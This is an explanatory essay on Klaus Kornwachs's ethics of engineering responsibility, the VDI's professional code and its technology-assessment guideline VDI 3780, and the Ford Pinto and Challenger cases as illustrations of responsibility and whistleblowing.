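# Klaus Kornwachs on engineers' responsibility and technology assessment

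## Klaus Kornwachs, his book for engineers and the VDI

Klaus Kornwachs (born 1947) is a German physicist and philosopher of technology. He writes about engineers' responsibilities and how to assess a technology before it is built and while it is in use. He did much of this work in or close to the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the Association of German Engineers, which issues technical guidelines and a professional code. His most accessible book, *Philosophie für Ingenieure* ("Philosophy for Engineers"), was first published in 2015. It is intended for readers with technical training, who are usually somewhat suspicious of philosophers.

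### From physics to the philosophy of technology

Kornwachs studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Tübingen, Freiburg and Kaiserslautern between 1966 and 1973, according to *Klaus Kornwachs*, a short vita from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He wrote his diploma thesis on molecular spectroscopy and his 1976 doctoral thesis on the analytic philosophy of language. In 1979 he joined the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research. He worked at two of its institutes in Stuttgart and finally headed a department for research on qualifications and technology assessment. From 1987 to 1989 he also advised a Bundestag commission of inquiry on technology assessment.

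In *Philosophie für Ingenieure*, Kornwachs (2018) looks back with some irony on these thirteen and a half years among engineers. His colleagues found his systems analyses useful but at first saw no use for his thoughts on the theory of science. They changed their minds when they noticed that the question "what am I actually doing here?" could help a doctoral student organize a thesis. One colleague still complained that philosophers knew nothing and had a bombastic term for everything, a complaint Kornwachs concedes was not entirely wrong.

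From September 1992 to April 2011 he held the chair for philosophy of technology at the Brandenburg Technical University in Cottbus. He is a member of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, for which he edited *Technologisches Wissen* (2010), a volume on technical knowledge. He also wrote a general introduction to the field, *Philosophie der Technik* (2013). His mixed training is not so unusual in Germany. His lecture slides from June 2018, *Wieviel Philosophie braucht die Ingenieurskunst?* (Kornwachs, 2018), list Günter Ropohl, Friedrich Rapp and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum among the scientists and engineers who also learned philosophy.

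He led the VDI's section on society and technology until January 2009. His start date is less clear, because the vita from KIT gives 2001 in its running text and January 2003 in its list of committees. The difference matters a little because the section drafted the VDI's professional code, published in March 2002, and he would have been leading the section at that time only if the earlier date is right.

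### *Philosophie für Ingenieure*

The title goes back to the mathematics books of Kornwachs's student days, which taught differential equations "for engineers". These books left out most of the proofs and showed how to calculate. Kornwachs asks whether philosophy can be taught in the same way. He writes that the usual academic book takes readers from Plato through Leibniz to Hegel and Kant, which teaches them a lot of history but doesn't solve their problem.

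He begins instead with a conversation at work. An engineer is preparing to release a prototype that is fully recyclable but expensive, and every half hour he asks a Frau S. whether he should go ahead. He says his job is to make a product that works and meets the specification, and asks how he should know what people want. When pressed on what he wants himself, he admits that he would like an environmentally friendly product but would not like to pay more for it. The other speaker suggests that this is a contradiction, but the engineer finds the talk too philosophical and picks up the telephone.

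Kornwachs then describes a meeting. One participant thinks about cost, another about the environment, and others about the company's image, safety or appearance. Some doubt that the design will work properly. Suppose they vote five to one for the more economical design, and the dissenter wants more safety. Does the majority settle who is right? Engineers like to reply that nobody can vote against physics. Kornwachs agrees, but adds that in his experience competent experts still disagree about how to read the data, which hypotheses fit and what the design will cost. Physics can rule out some options but cannot rank the rest, so the people in the meeting have to give each other reasons for their ranking.

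The introduction offers six methods for that work, each with a rough explanation and a small exercise: phenomenology (looking at a thing before having a theory of it), the analysis of concepts, interpretation, logical analysis, philosophy of science and ethical reflection. In one exercise, Kornwachs asks whether an object that conducts electricity must be a metal, given that all metals conduct electricity. In another, he asks whether "force equals mass times acceleration" is a definition, a law of nature or a rule for measuring. The exercise on ethics is harder. A mining company wants to dig up a village in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, for its lignite. The residents want to keep their home, opponents of coal point to damage to health and the environment, and supporters point to jobs and a secure power supply. Kornwachs asks whether a home may be weighed against jobs. He prints no solutions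 at the back, because he wants the reader to do the thinking.

In the second chapter of *Philosophie für Ingenieure*, Kornwachs tells a joke about four experts whose car breaks down on a country road. The electrical engineer suspects the ignition coil, but the mechanical engineer points out that the car is a diesel. The computer scientist wants everyone to get out, lock the doors, unlock them and start again, and the philosopher wants to return to the purpose of the journey. For Kornwachs, something has failed only if somebody expected it to do something else, so what counts as a failure depends on who is looking. He holds that technical disasters happen because people built the thing wrongly, skipped the maintenance or reckoned with weaker storms, never because the laws of nature failed. A disaster therefore immediately raises the question of who is responsible. This question is harder to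 answer for bridges and large plants, because engineers can test the components in a laboratory but can test the whole only in operation.

The book has fifteen chapters. The first is about why anyone needs philosophy, and the second is about failure. Chapters 3 to 9 cover technical knowledge, invention, novelty, testing, the difference between being correct and working, simulation, and chance and complexity. Chapters 10 to 12 cover unintended uses, means that come to determine ends, and the organisations that every technology needs in order to run. Chapter 13 is about responsibility, chapter 14 is about autonomy, and the last chapter discusses whether engineers merely provide a service or help to shape the conditions in which people live.

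An earlier edition of *Philosophie für Ingenieure* had fourteen chapters, none of them on autonomy. For the third edition of 2018, Kornwachs added the chapter on robots and autonomous systems, as well as material on big data and whether it can replace scientific method. He also added the diesel scandal to the chapter on responsibility. Critics had objected that its main case, the Ford Pinto, was old. He kept it because, in his view, Ford's managers had weighed the expected claims of accident victims against the cost of a safer design, and he saw the same kind of calculation in the diesel affair. There seems to be no fourth edition, since the online shop Galaxus was still offering the 2018 edition in June 2026.

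### The VDI's documents, 1950 to 2021

The VDI was already familiar with the quarrel in Kornwachs's meeting and had a guideline for it. The association's interest in such questions began with its own past. König (2025), in *„Nazifizierung“ und „Entnazifizierung“ der Ingenieure*, a history of the association's leaders under National Socialism, counts Fritz Todt, Hitler's armaments minister from 1940, among its chairmen. In 1950, after a conference on the engineer's responsibility, the VDI published a *Bekenntnis des Ingenieurs*, an engineer's pledge of six short paragraphs. Kitano, in *ドイツにおける技術倫理の特徴*, a Japanese study of German engineering ethics from 2009, reads the pledge as a response to the association's part in the war. In 1956 the VDI set up its group "Mensch und Technik" (people and technology) to bring engineers together with other disciplines, because they had thought too much in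 professional isolation. Kornwachs later led this group, which took the name "Gesellschaft und Technik" in 2004.

A modern code of ethics took far longer. American engineering societies wrote codes one after another while the Germans held back, and Kitano gives institutional reasons for this. Inspection bodies such as the TÜV already supervised technical installations. The VDI and the standards institute DIN were drafting technical rules with legal weight, and labour law gave German engineers much of the protection against dismissal that Americans sought in their codes. German views changed partly because of an American case, in which engineers on BART, the rapid transit system of the San Francisco Bay Area, lost their jobs after correctly warning of safety defects. The theme of the 1991 German engineers' congress was responsibility, and in 1997 the VDI appointed a committee on it.

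The VDI published the result in March 2002 as *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (ethical principles of the engineering profession). In his foreword, the association's president credits the "VDI philosophers", working with people from other disciplines. One clause, on preserving the conditions for responsible action, is very close to a principle that Kornwachs had defended since the 1990s. The VDI revised the code in September 2021, adding passages on AI-based systems.

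The VDI issued its guideline on technology assessment, VDI 3780, in March 1991, between the pledge and the code. The September 2000 edition, VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000), is in German and English, and DIN Media, which sells it, still marks it as current. The guideline sets out eight values for judging technology, from functioning to the quality of society, and the 2002 code adopted this list.

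A VDI guideline is a technical rule, not a law. The association sets out the procedure for writing one in guideline VDI 1000. A committee of unpaid experts from the interested parties drafts the text. They must reach consensus, which VDI (2021) takes to mean no sustained opposition on matters of substance, so they need not be unanimous. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the committee has to deal with the objections before the VDI adopts the final version.

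Parliaments do not vote on VDI guidelines, but a guideline can still acquire legal force, because legislators may refer to it in an act or ordinance and companies may write it into a contract. It can also help define open legal terms such as "state of the art". This matters in court, where, as Kornwachs notes, a chief engineer is in serious trouble if someone can show that he ignored the state of science and technology. Following a guideline does not fully protect an engineer, however. The VDI tells practitioners that they act correctly when they follow one, but it warns in the same document that they remain responsible for what they do and act at their own risk.

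### Technology assessment and responsibility

Technology assessment (*Technikbewertung*) means systematically studying a technology's effects and alternatives and judging them against stated values. A related German word, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, emphasizes estimating the effects. English uses "technology assessment" for both.

The glossary of VDI 3780 explains the reasoning behind the definition most clearly. The teacher-training service Lehrerfortbildung BW reproduces it, lightly edited, as *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*. A technology is always a means to some goal and never an end in itself. But using it has other consequences too, some of them unwelcome, and whoever looks for them usually discovers goals that nobody had written down. An assessor therefore has to judge the technology by all its consequences as well as by its fitness for the declared purpose,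 and can find the criteria for doing so only by referring to values. The energy-saving lamp, which Kornwachs uses in his second chapter, is an example. It gives more light per unit of electricity than the old bulb, but the comparison is less one-sided when it includes disposal, which he expects to become very expensive in the long run.

Responsibility needs a definition because the word can refer to anything from a job duty to a matter of conscience. In *Ethics and Engineering*, Kornwachs (2004) starts from the Roman law idea that a person has to answer questions before a court about what he has done of his own free will. He derives the parts of the concept from this. A subject, who acts freely and had other options, is responsible for an object, which is the action and the full extent of its effects. The subject answers to an instance (the German *Instanz*), which may be a court or an employer,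 but also one's children, history or God. Sanctions must also be possible, from reward to punishment and liability. Kornwachs also counts a time horizon on a human scale among the conditions for responsible action, and he doubts that anyone can say anything reliable about how a nuclear waste deposit will behave over 2,000 years.

If any of these parts is missing or vague, people can talk about responsibility at length without settling anything. The engineer with the recyclable prototype is an example. He is plainly a subject, and the object he accepts is a product that works and meets the specification. The other speaker wants the object to include disposal, which would lengthen the time horizon by years and bring in people who never appear in Frau S.'s office. They disagree about how far the engineer's responsibility extends and to whom he must answer, and more technical data on the prototype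 would not resolve that.

The word "responsibility" became central to the German debate rather late. Kornwachs dates its rise to *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that earlier ethics had dealt with actions whose effects stayed close to the agent in space and time, whereas modern technology affects people not yet born. He concluded that the present generation must act so that genuine human life on earth can continue. The VDI had held its conference on the engineer's responsibility almost thirty years earlier, but Jonas gave the subject a philosophical argument and a wide public. Many professional associations passed codes in the years that followed. Kornwachs found these not very systematic and thought they reflected rather too much suspicion that immoral interests were at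 work everywhere.

### General ethics, applied to engineering

Kornwachs rejects the idea of a special ethics for engineers. He sees environmental, medical and engineering ethics as versions of one general theory, adapted to different fields. His reason is that cultures and professions agree to a surprising extent on values and differ mainly in how they rank them. A journalist and a politician, for example, both value truth but weigh it differently when it conflicts with something else. In this theory, people in every field derive norms from a principle and a set of values ranked by priority, and then derive rules for acting from those norms.

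There may be less agreement than this suggests. In the same article Kornwachs allows that something can count as a value in one culture and not in another, and two people who both endorse "safety" may mean different things by it. But his case against a separate ethics requires only the weaker claim that an engineer's duties have to be justified by reasons that also hold for everyone else, so it does not depend on universal agreement. The VDI took the same position in its 2002 code, where the specific responsibility of engineers follows the principles of general moral responsibility.

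Kornwachs also thinks that the old ethics is insufficient as it stands. In the introduction to his book, he reports a growing sense that the classical theories, from Aristotle to Kant, left open who is responsible for what in a complex world with a highly developed division of labour. The 2004 article accordingly ends with a call for "a widening and improving of our well-known ethics". This widening has to start from the distinctive way engineers work. They choose means based on knowledge that may be incomplete, often for goals that an employer has set, so they are responsible for the quality of that knowledge and for accepting the goal as well as for the action itself.

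## How to work out what an engineer is responsible for

In a 2004 article, Kornwachs defines responsibility in terms of a subject, an object and an instance, and shows how an engineer can use this definition. He divides a technical action into steps, from the choice of a goal to the side effects, and asks who has to answer for each step and to whom.

### From "A causes B" to "try A"

Philosophers often explain an action by working backwards to the goal behind it. Peter knows that only the train will get him to Amsterdam tonight, and he hurries to catch it, so he presumably wants to go to Amsterdam. They call this the practical syllogism. An engineer works forwards from the goal. She wants B and knows that A causes B, so she tries A. Kornwachs calls this the pragmatic syllogism. Its result is a technical rule, "B per A", which means "to obtain B, do A".

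The step is not a valid deduction. Suppose that heating a certain glue makes it set. Someone who wants the glue to set may not have to heat it, because ultraviolet light might also work. In *Philosophie für Ingenieure*, Kornwachs makes the same point with C, D and E, other means to B that may still be undiscovered. The step also moves from a statement about glue to an instruction for a person, and only the person's decision to pursue B can connect the two. He adds that one can always try it, and that this works in most cases.

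According to Kornwachs, engineers can sometimes prove by logic that they must not do something, but they cannot prove in the same way that they should do something. For example, if heat always cracks a housing, and the housing must not crack, then nobody may heat it.

Since the rule does not follow from the causal law, people can use it without knowing the law. A trainee, for example, can operate a machine without knowing the physics behind it. For Kornwachs, a rule is effective or ineffective, never true or false, and much of what engineers do successfully still has no scientific explanation. But someone who does not know why a rule works will not know when it is about to fail.

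The engineer is therefore responsible for the action A, the goal B and the knowledge behind the rule. If nobody has the causal knowledge, she is still responsible for the rule's effectiveness. In practice, A brings about B only with a certain probability, which she should estimate if she can. A also has side effects, some of which nobody wanted or foresaw.

### The conservation principle

Kornwachs wants a principle that people with different values could share. He proposes that one should act so that everyone involved remains able to act responsibly. He regards this as a generalisation of Kant's categorical imperative, the test of whether one's own rule of action could be a law for everybody. He argues that if the ability to act responsibly is part of human dignity and a good life, then people owe it to one another to preserve it.

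The conditions to be preserved are those in his definition of responsibility, from real options to a human time horizon. Several duties follow for engineers, including a duty to know, because people cannot properly answer for effects they never tried to find out about. Engineers also have to pass on what they know about long-term effects. People who live near a nuclear waste repository centuries from now can't decide sensibly where to dig unless somebody has told them what is there. Stefan Berndes and Kornwachs had already presented a paper on this problem at a 1996 conference on radioactive waste in Las Vegas.

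Another duty is to keep options open. Kornwachs asks for "free design" as well as free research, so that there is always an alternative, A′ or A″, that would also lead to B. Finally, engineers should avoid putting other people in dilemmas, because someone with only unacceptable options can no longer act responsibly, however conscientiously they choose.

The principle is much harder to apply when one person can keep their freedom to act only by reducing someone else's. Kornwachs gives the example of a country that could give up nuclear energy to prevent another Chernobyl, although some people predict that this would lead to an energy shortage and economic collapse. The principle protects both the people near the reactor, who would lose options in an accident, and the many others who would lose options in a collapse, but it does not rank the two groups.

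He replies with a procedure in which each side must restate the other's moral position in its own terms, so that it understands the position even if it does not accept it. This can help, since the two sides may disagree mainly about the forecasts. But if they understand each other and still want incompatible things, the principle gives them no way to decide. Kornwachs accepts that some dilemmas have no solution.

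### The table

To apply the principle, Kornwachs sets the steps of a technical action against the conditions of responsibility. With the wording slightly simplified, his table looks like this:

| | Knowledge (A causes B; B per A) | Goal B | Action A | Effect B and its probability | Side effects and their probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free choice** | Free research; alternatives | Open discussion | No compulsion to do A | – | – |
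| **Subject** | Who is in charge? Duty to know | Duty to reflect on B if side effects are known | Individual or group | Producer's liability | Liability of whoever caused them |
| **Object** | Reliability of knowledge and rule; duty to estimate the probability of B | Choice of B | The action itself | Can probability be moralised? | Responsible for surprises? |
| **Instance** | Scientists and engineers | Market, boss, conscience | The organisation | Everyone involved | Everyone who could be involved |
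| **Time horizon** | How long the knowledge remains valid | Time to plan, decide and act; long-term effects | Duration of the action | Long-term effects; sustainability | Sustainability; moratorium or slowing down |
| **Sanctions** | Perhaps none; technical standards, codes of ethics | None in law | Legal, social and moral institutions | Polluter pays | Unclear |

The column on knowledge is the most practical. An engineer must always check the reliability of the rule and of any causal claim behind it. The engineer answers to other scientists and engineers (the "instance"), since they can judge the work. They can punish fraud and plagiarism but have hardly any sanction for honest ignorance. An engineer who violates a technical standard, however, may face severe penalties.

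The column on the goal is harder to apply. Kornwachs holds engineers responsible for choosing or accepting a goal if they are free to do so, but he admits that the employer usually sets it. He therefore wants a professional code that protects engineers who question a goal on moral grounds. He also thinks engineers who cannot resolve the conflict should be free to leave the company without penalties or damage to their job prospects. Most employees do not have this freedom, so the condition described in this cell still has to be created.

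Kornwachs leaves the last column partly open. He strongly doubts that an engineer can be responsible for a surprise, and he does not know who should be liable for one that ends in disaster. Much depends on how surprising the effect really was to the person who caused it.

The question mark over probability comes from the objection that probability cannot be moralised. Kornwachs attributes this objection to Armin Grunwald, Günter Ropohl and Gerhard Banse, who have all written on technology and risk. If two engineers take the same small risk with the same care and only one has an accident, it seems odd to blame her for the probability. Kornwachs replies that engineers can at least look for possible effects without calculating probabilities. They can sketch what would happen if a technology developed quickly, normally or slowly, and list the areas it might affect. He concedes that this does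 not remove the uncertainty, but he thinks engineers should have a duty to do it.

This is a reasonable answer for surprises, because it makes engineers responsible for looking for risks, not for bad luck. It doesn't help an engineer decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk that is already known, and Kornwachs offers no threshold for that decision.

### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Kornwachs's source is *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 article in Mother Jones by the journalist Mark Dowie. Dowie wrote that Ford had delayed inexpensive improvements for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis showed they were not worth the cost.

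Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) also printed the calculation. The benefits of a safer design were 180 fewer burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 fewer serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 fewer burnt vehicles at $700 each, or $49.5 million in total. The costs were $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or about $137 million.

These figures do not fit the Pinto. Mother Jones itself put the number of Pintos on the road at just over two million, and the heading of the calculation refers to a rollover test. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined the memo in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (*Rutgers Law Review*, 1991). According to a summary in the trade publication WardsAuto, he found that the memo was about rollovers in American vehicles in general, not rear-end collisions. He also found that Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who themselves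 put a value on human life, and that it did not deal with compensation claims.

This is a problem for Kornwachs, who kept the Pinto in his 2018 edition because of that supposed trade-off between claims and costs. The memo shows that Ford put a price on deaths when it discussed safety rules with regulators, but not that Ford decided to let Pinto drivers burn because damages were cheaper.

The Pinto was also not unusually deadly overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on blame and risk that relies heavily on Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small and compact cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. In rear-end collisions with fire, the Pinto had a higher fatality rate than comparable cars (2.74 against 2.24). But that comparison is shaky because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, and later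 Pintos that Ford had already modified.

Kornwachs also gets the legal outcome wrong, or at least leaves a wrong impression. He wrote in 2004 that in well-known cases engineers and managers had been astonished to find themselves in court and then in jail, and he cited Dowie's article as an example. In the Indiana criminal case, the defendant was Ford itself. Three teenage girls had died in 1978 when their 1973 Pinto caught fire after a collision. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002) records that in 1980 the jury found Ford not guilty on three counts of reckless homicide.

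The verdict did not clear the design, because the jury had to answer a much narrower question. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), the judge limited the issue of recklessness to whether Ford had pursued the recall too slowly in the 41 days between the recall and the crash. During the trial, The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported that he had also refused to admit documents the prosecutor considered crucial. Jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree Indiana's homicide law required.

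Kornwachs's procedure helps with some questions about the Pinto more than others. The Pinto failed rear-end crash tests that the Chevrolet Vega passed, so fire belongs among the side effects Ford could foresee. But every manufacturer accepts some fatal risk, and neither the table nor the principle determines how much is too much. The principle is more useful for judging the 41 days. Car owners who have not heard about a defect cannot decide whether to go on driving, so a slow recall takes away one of the conditions for acting responsibly. This criticism of Ford does not depend on the memo.

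### Challenger and the management hat

Kornwachs uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to illustrate a conflict between roles. In his account, taken from a German magazine, a NASA manager told the young engineer Roger Boisjoly to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

Boisjoly himself told it differently to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He said the speaker was Jerry Mason, a senior vice president at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and that Mason was speaking to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. Boisjoly gives the same account at the Online Ethics Center.

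The correction improves the example because Lund did have two roles, as an engineer and as a manager. That evening he had presented his engineers' recommendation not to launch if the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). A NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a five-minute break that lasted about half an hour. After Mason's remark, the managers drew up reasons for launching. Nobody asked Boisjoly to change hats. He had argued against the launch until he saw that nobody was listening, and the managers then decided without him.

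For such conflicts Kornwachs adopts the philosopher Hans Lenk's rule that universal moral responsibility takes precedence over role responsibility. An engineer's conscience is a higher authority than the boss. He acknowledges that people who do not believe in a universal moral law will need another account of what "universal" means. The more immediate difficulty at Thiokol was that the rule cannot help people who do not believe they are endangering anyone. Lund and Mason remembered a rational discussion of the engineering facts that ended in a judgement call.

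The column on knowledge is a better guide to what went wrong. Normally the contractor had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol's engineers were instead trying to prove that evening that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but he knew the cold was taking them in the wrong direction. The technical rule for sealing the joint had worked within a certain range of temperatures, with some damage to the rings. Outside that range, Boisjoly could not give a probability of failure, and nobody could give a probability of success.

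Kornwachs asks engineers to estimate probabilities where possible, but he does not settle what they should do otherwise. He mentions a moratorium only as a question. The Challenger case suggests that the table needs another rule: whoever proposes the action must show that the knowledge behind it is good enough. Without such a rule, a manager can turn an engineer's honest "I don't know" into a reason to proceed.

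### Who answers when everyone has signed

No single person decided to launch Challenger in full knowledge of the danger. NASA's booster project manager had repeatedly waived a launch restriction he had imposed because of the O-ring seals, and the senior officials above him did not know about the restriction. Thiokol certified the boosters as ready for flight. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews.

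Groups and committees make most of the decisions in a large organisation, and the firm can often show that everybody followed the formal rules. Kornwachs calls this a diffusion of responsibility. The same difficulty arises with cars, because no one develops a car alone.

In *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik*, the philosopher Christoph Hubig concludes that individuals cannot be the main bearers of responsibility for the consequences of technology. They know too little, because effects accumulate and interact, and users do things with a product that its designers never expected. Institutions also shape individuals' choices by rewarding some goals and punishing others, while organisations provide or withhold the means to pursue them. Hubig mentions that people at the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection service, were asking whether the last inspector to check an installation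 could still bear the whole responsibility for an accident.

Hubig anticipates the objection that this invites people to blame the system. He replies that institutions are only "as-if subjects". Real people hold power in them and represent them, and others can criticise those people and hold them to account. He also wants to reorganise institutions so that individuals can exercise responsibility. In return, individuals have to work through institutions and influence them if they want to preserve the conditions that allow them to act.

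That brings Hubig very close to the conservation principle, and Kornwachs has no theoretical reply to the rest of the objection. In 2004 he conceded that nobody had yet developed a satisfactory theory of collective responsibility. The problem was still open in 2021, when he co-wrote acatech's *Responsibility in Companies and Institutions for Sustainable Technology Development*. The law can treat a company as a legal person, but according to the paper, ethics has no equivalent "moral person". Kornwachs therefore offers a practical response, which is that organisations should change their procedures to support individual responsibility if they weaken it.

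### Whistleblowing without heroes

Most people are not heroes, and Kornwachs thinks organisations should take this into account. He wants engineers to shape technology and organisations so that "non-heroic" solutions are possible. An engineer who has to risk a career to report a defect is already in the kind of dilemma the conservation principle is meant to prevent.

The VDI's 2002 code lists informing the public and refusing to continue the work as last resorts for such conflicts. Both require a good deal of heroism, since engineers may fear losing their position. An Audi representative told acatech that employees under pressure may even resort to illicit practices, such as software that manipulates emission figures, to protect their careers.

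acatech recommends that companies consider ombuds offices, where employees can raise a concern confidentially and without fear of punishment. The VDI had suggested something similar in 2003. acatech's model borrows from the German civil service, where officials who consider an instruction unlawful must object to their superior and can then take the matter one level higher. If the second superior confirms the instruction, they generally have to carry it out. In a company, acatech proposes, an employee whose superior rejects the objection could call in an ombudsperson. If there are several ombudspersons, management and the works council would appoint them jointly.

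This would make it much easier to speak up, but it has limits. A formal objection passes responsibility to the superior. That protects the engineer but doesn't help the people at risk unless somebody changes the decision. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small team. acatech acknowledges that companies still need a way to distinguish genuine whistleblowers from habitual complainers and people who want to harm the firm.

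Whether an ombuds office can help also depends on timing. At Thiokol about ten engineers were in the room, everyone knew who opposed the launch, and the managers took half an hour to reverse the recommendation. An ombuds office could hardly have intervened that night. It might have helped the previous autumn, because Boisjoly told the Commission that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on the resilience of the O-rings.

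## How to assess a technology and settle conflicts between values

An engineer who objects just before a launch is usually too late. The VDI wants people to examine a technology much earlier, and it wrote VDI 3780 to give them shared terms for doing so.

### The procedure in VDI 3780

*Technology assessment* (2000), the English text of VDI's guideline, uses "technology" to cover machines, the actions and institutions through which people make them, and the activities in which people use them. An assessment of the car would therefore also cover car factories and driving. VDI addresses the guideline to everyone involved in decisions about new technology, including scientists, planners and managers.

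Under the guideline, assessors analyse the state of a technology and how it might develop, and estimate its direct and indirect consequences. They then judge these consequences by stated goals and values and work out options to support a reasoned decision.

It is easy to confuse estimating a technology's effects with judging them. Hubig and Ropohl, in *Funkkolleg Technik*, a German radio course of the 1990s, separate three tasks. Assessors first estimate what a technology will do, which is difficult because experts often disagree. They then classify each effect as an opportunity or a risk, and decide whether the risks are tolerable and whether benefits and risks are distributed fairly. Only then do they evaluate the technology as a whole. A court similarly decides whether a killing was murder or manslaughter before it passes sentence. The court can rely on statutes for sentencing, but the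 law regulates only a small part of how people plan, design and buy technology.

An annex to the guideline describes selected methods, among them expert surveys, risk analysis, scenarios and cost-benefit analysis. The VDI warns that it offers no "instant prescriptions" for a particular case. Geldermann's handbook chapter on production management (2018, in *Integrierte Technikbewertung*) describes a more concrete procedure. She and her colleagues first tried it in 1999 on iron and steel production. They screened the candidate techniques, measured the flows of materials and energy, and calculated environmental, technical and economic indicators. They then weighted the indicators and tested how sensitive the result was to changes. They could stop at an earlier stage if the choice was already clear.

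### Eight values without a ranking

The weights are based on the eight values. Lehrerfortbildung BW reproduces what the VDI includes under each. Functioning covers reliability, service life and technical efficiency. Economic efficiency covers a firm's costs, profits and survival, while prosperity covers the whole economy, including employment and fair distribution. Safety means protecting life and limb and keeping risks low. Health includes mental well-being and the burdens people face at work and at home. Environmental quality covers landscapes, species, resources and emissions. Personal development includes freedom of action, creativity and privacy, and the quality of society includes participation, solidarity, transparency and justice.

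Some of these values serve others. A washing machine with a longer service life saves resources, so better functioning serves environmental quality. But if the manufacturer sells fewer machines as a result, the improvement competes with economic efficiency. In its glossary, the VDI calls the first relation instrumental. It calls the relation competition when pursuing one goal makes another harder to reach, and indifference when people can pursue both without interference. An assessor who sorts the values this way can at least see where a choice is necessary, since values that only serve each other don't need to be ranked.

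VDI devotes a section of the guideline to the relationships among the values but does not say which value takes priority when they conflict. Geldermann concludes that assessors have to weigh the values and set priorities for each problem.

Kornwachs thinks this restraint is right. He stresses that the list is a proposal, not an obligation, and prints it in alphabetical order to avoid suggesting a ranking. He thinks people should start with the list and then find the priorities that express their own moral outlook, which would at least make the discussion more transparent.

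He also allows additions to the list, such as stability or "error friendliness", a system's capacity to cope with mistakes. But he thinks an assessment with only seven of the values can no longer be comprehensive. He compares the list to the axioms of a logical system. If an axiom is removed, the system no longer determines everything it should, but an independent axiom can be added without causing a contradiction.

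The comparison is only partly convincing. An assessment that leaves out environmental quality will indeed have no category for a dead river. But Kornwachs does not show that eight is the right number of values, and some of them overlap, since bodily integrity comes under safety and physical well-being under health. An added value can also compete with the existing ones, so adding values is less harmless than the logical analogy suggests.

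Kornwachs thinks people mostly share values but rank them differently, so he expects most disputes to be about priorities. He describes an engineer who has to satisfy both safety and economic requirements. She can plot the possible designs on a chart with one axis for each, but she still has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable designs, and her colleagues may draw it elsewhere. The same problem arises in weighing knowledge against time to market, where the options range from "quick and dirty" to well-founded but too late. Kornwachs calls it a moral dilemma when every possible ranking leads to unacceptable consequences.

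### Side effects and surprises

An assessor can weigh only those effects that somebody has thought of. Kornwachs sorts side effects by whether anyone wants them, intends them and can foresee them:

| | Intended | Unintended but foreseeable | Unintended and unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | Over-engineering, marketing effects | Synergies | Positive surprise |
| **Unwanted** | "Crime" | Slippery slope argument | Technology assessment |

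The table's entries include both effects, such as synergies, and reasons for postponing an action, such as slippery slope arguments. A slippery slope argument holds that people should postpone an action, even one that is harmless in itself, if it may start a process with a foreseeable and unacceptable result. The table also doesn't specify who has to want the effect. A factory owner may welcome a saving that causes noise for the neighbours.

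The main difficulty lies in the last cell, unwanted surprises, where Kornwachs places technology assessment and where assessors have the least information. They can estimate the probability of a known effect, but not of one that nobody has imagined. Intuition helps a little, though he observes that public debates full of fears tend to produce more fears. Some people therefore propose a moratorium until more is known. Kornwachs points out that nuclear energy, genetically modified organisms and the World Wide Web all came into use without such knowledge. Waiting can also do harm, because people go without the benefit in the meantime.

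The fast, normal and slow development paths that Kornwachs asks engineers to sketch are useful here because assessors can list possible effects for each path without assigning probabilities. A slow path may leave time to write rules and train people. On a fast path, the new method may replace the old one before anybody knows whether they will need the old one again. If a problem appears on only one of the three lists, how fast to introduce the technology becomes part of the decision.

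The method takes little effort, but it varies only the speed. An effect unrelated to speed, such as an unknown toxic by-product, could be missing from all three lists.

### Rules for value conflicts

Once people have laid out the effects, they can sometimes settle a conflict without a general ranking of values. They may find that they meant different things by "safety", or agree on priorities for the case at hand. Kornwachs also mentions the rules lawyers use when two laws conflict: the higher law prevails over the lower, the specific over the general and the later over the earlier.

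For severe cases, Kornwachs turns to rules by the American philosopher Patricia Werhane and by Hans Lenk. The moral rights of individuals take precedence over utility. Public welfare takes precedence over private interests, unless those interests are moral ones. Under the first rule, a firm may not justify violating someone's rights by citing a large total benefit. But the rule includes no test for when a risk violates a right, and if every small risk of death did so, nobody would be allowed to build a car.

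The VDI wrote similar rules into its professional code. In clause 2.4 of the 2002 version, VDI gives four priorities for value conflicts:

- what is right for human beings before any rights of nature itself
- human rights before utility
- public welfare before private interests
- sufficient safety before functioning and economic efficiency

Clause 2.3 also prohibits engineers from developing products that have only immoral uses, such as those under an international ban, and from permitting incalculable dangers or uncontrollable risks.

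Under the more general clause 2.2 of 2002, engineers should preserve the conditions that let people act on their own responsibility, now and in future, and avoid *Sachzwänge*, practical constraints that leave people able only to react. Kitano relays examples from the VDI's committee. In one, a company's management sets such a short development deadline that nobody has time to assess the effects. In another, a lobbyist obstructs environmental and safety standards to protect an association's advantages.

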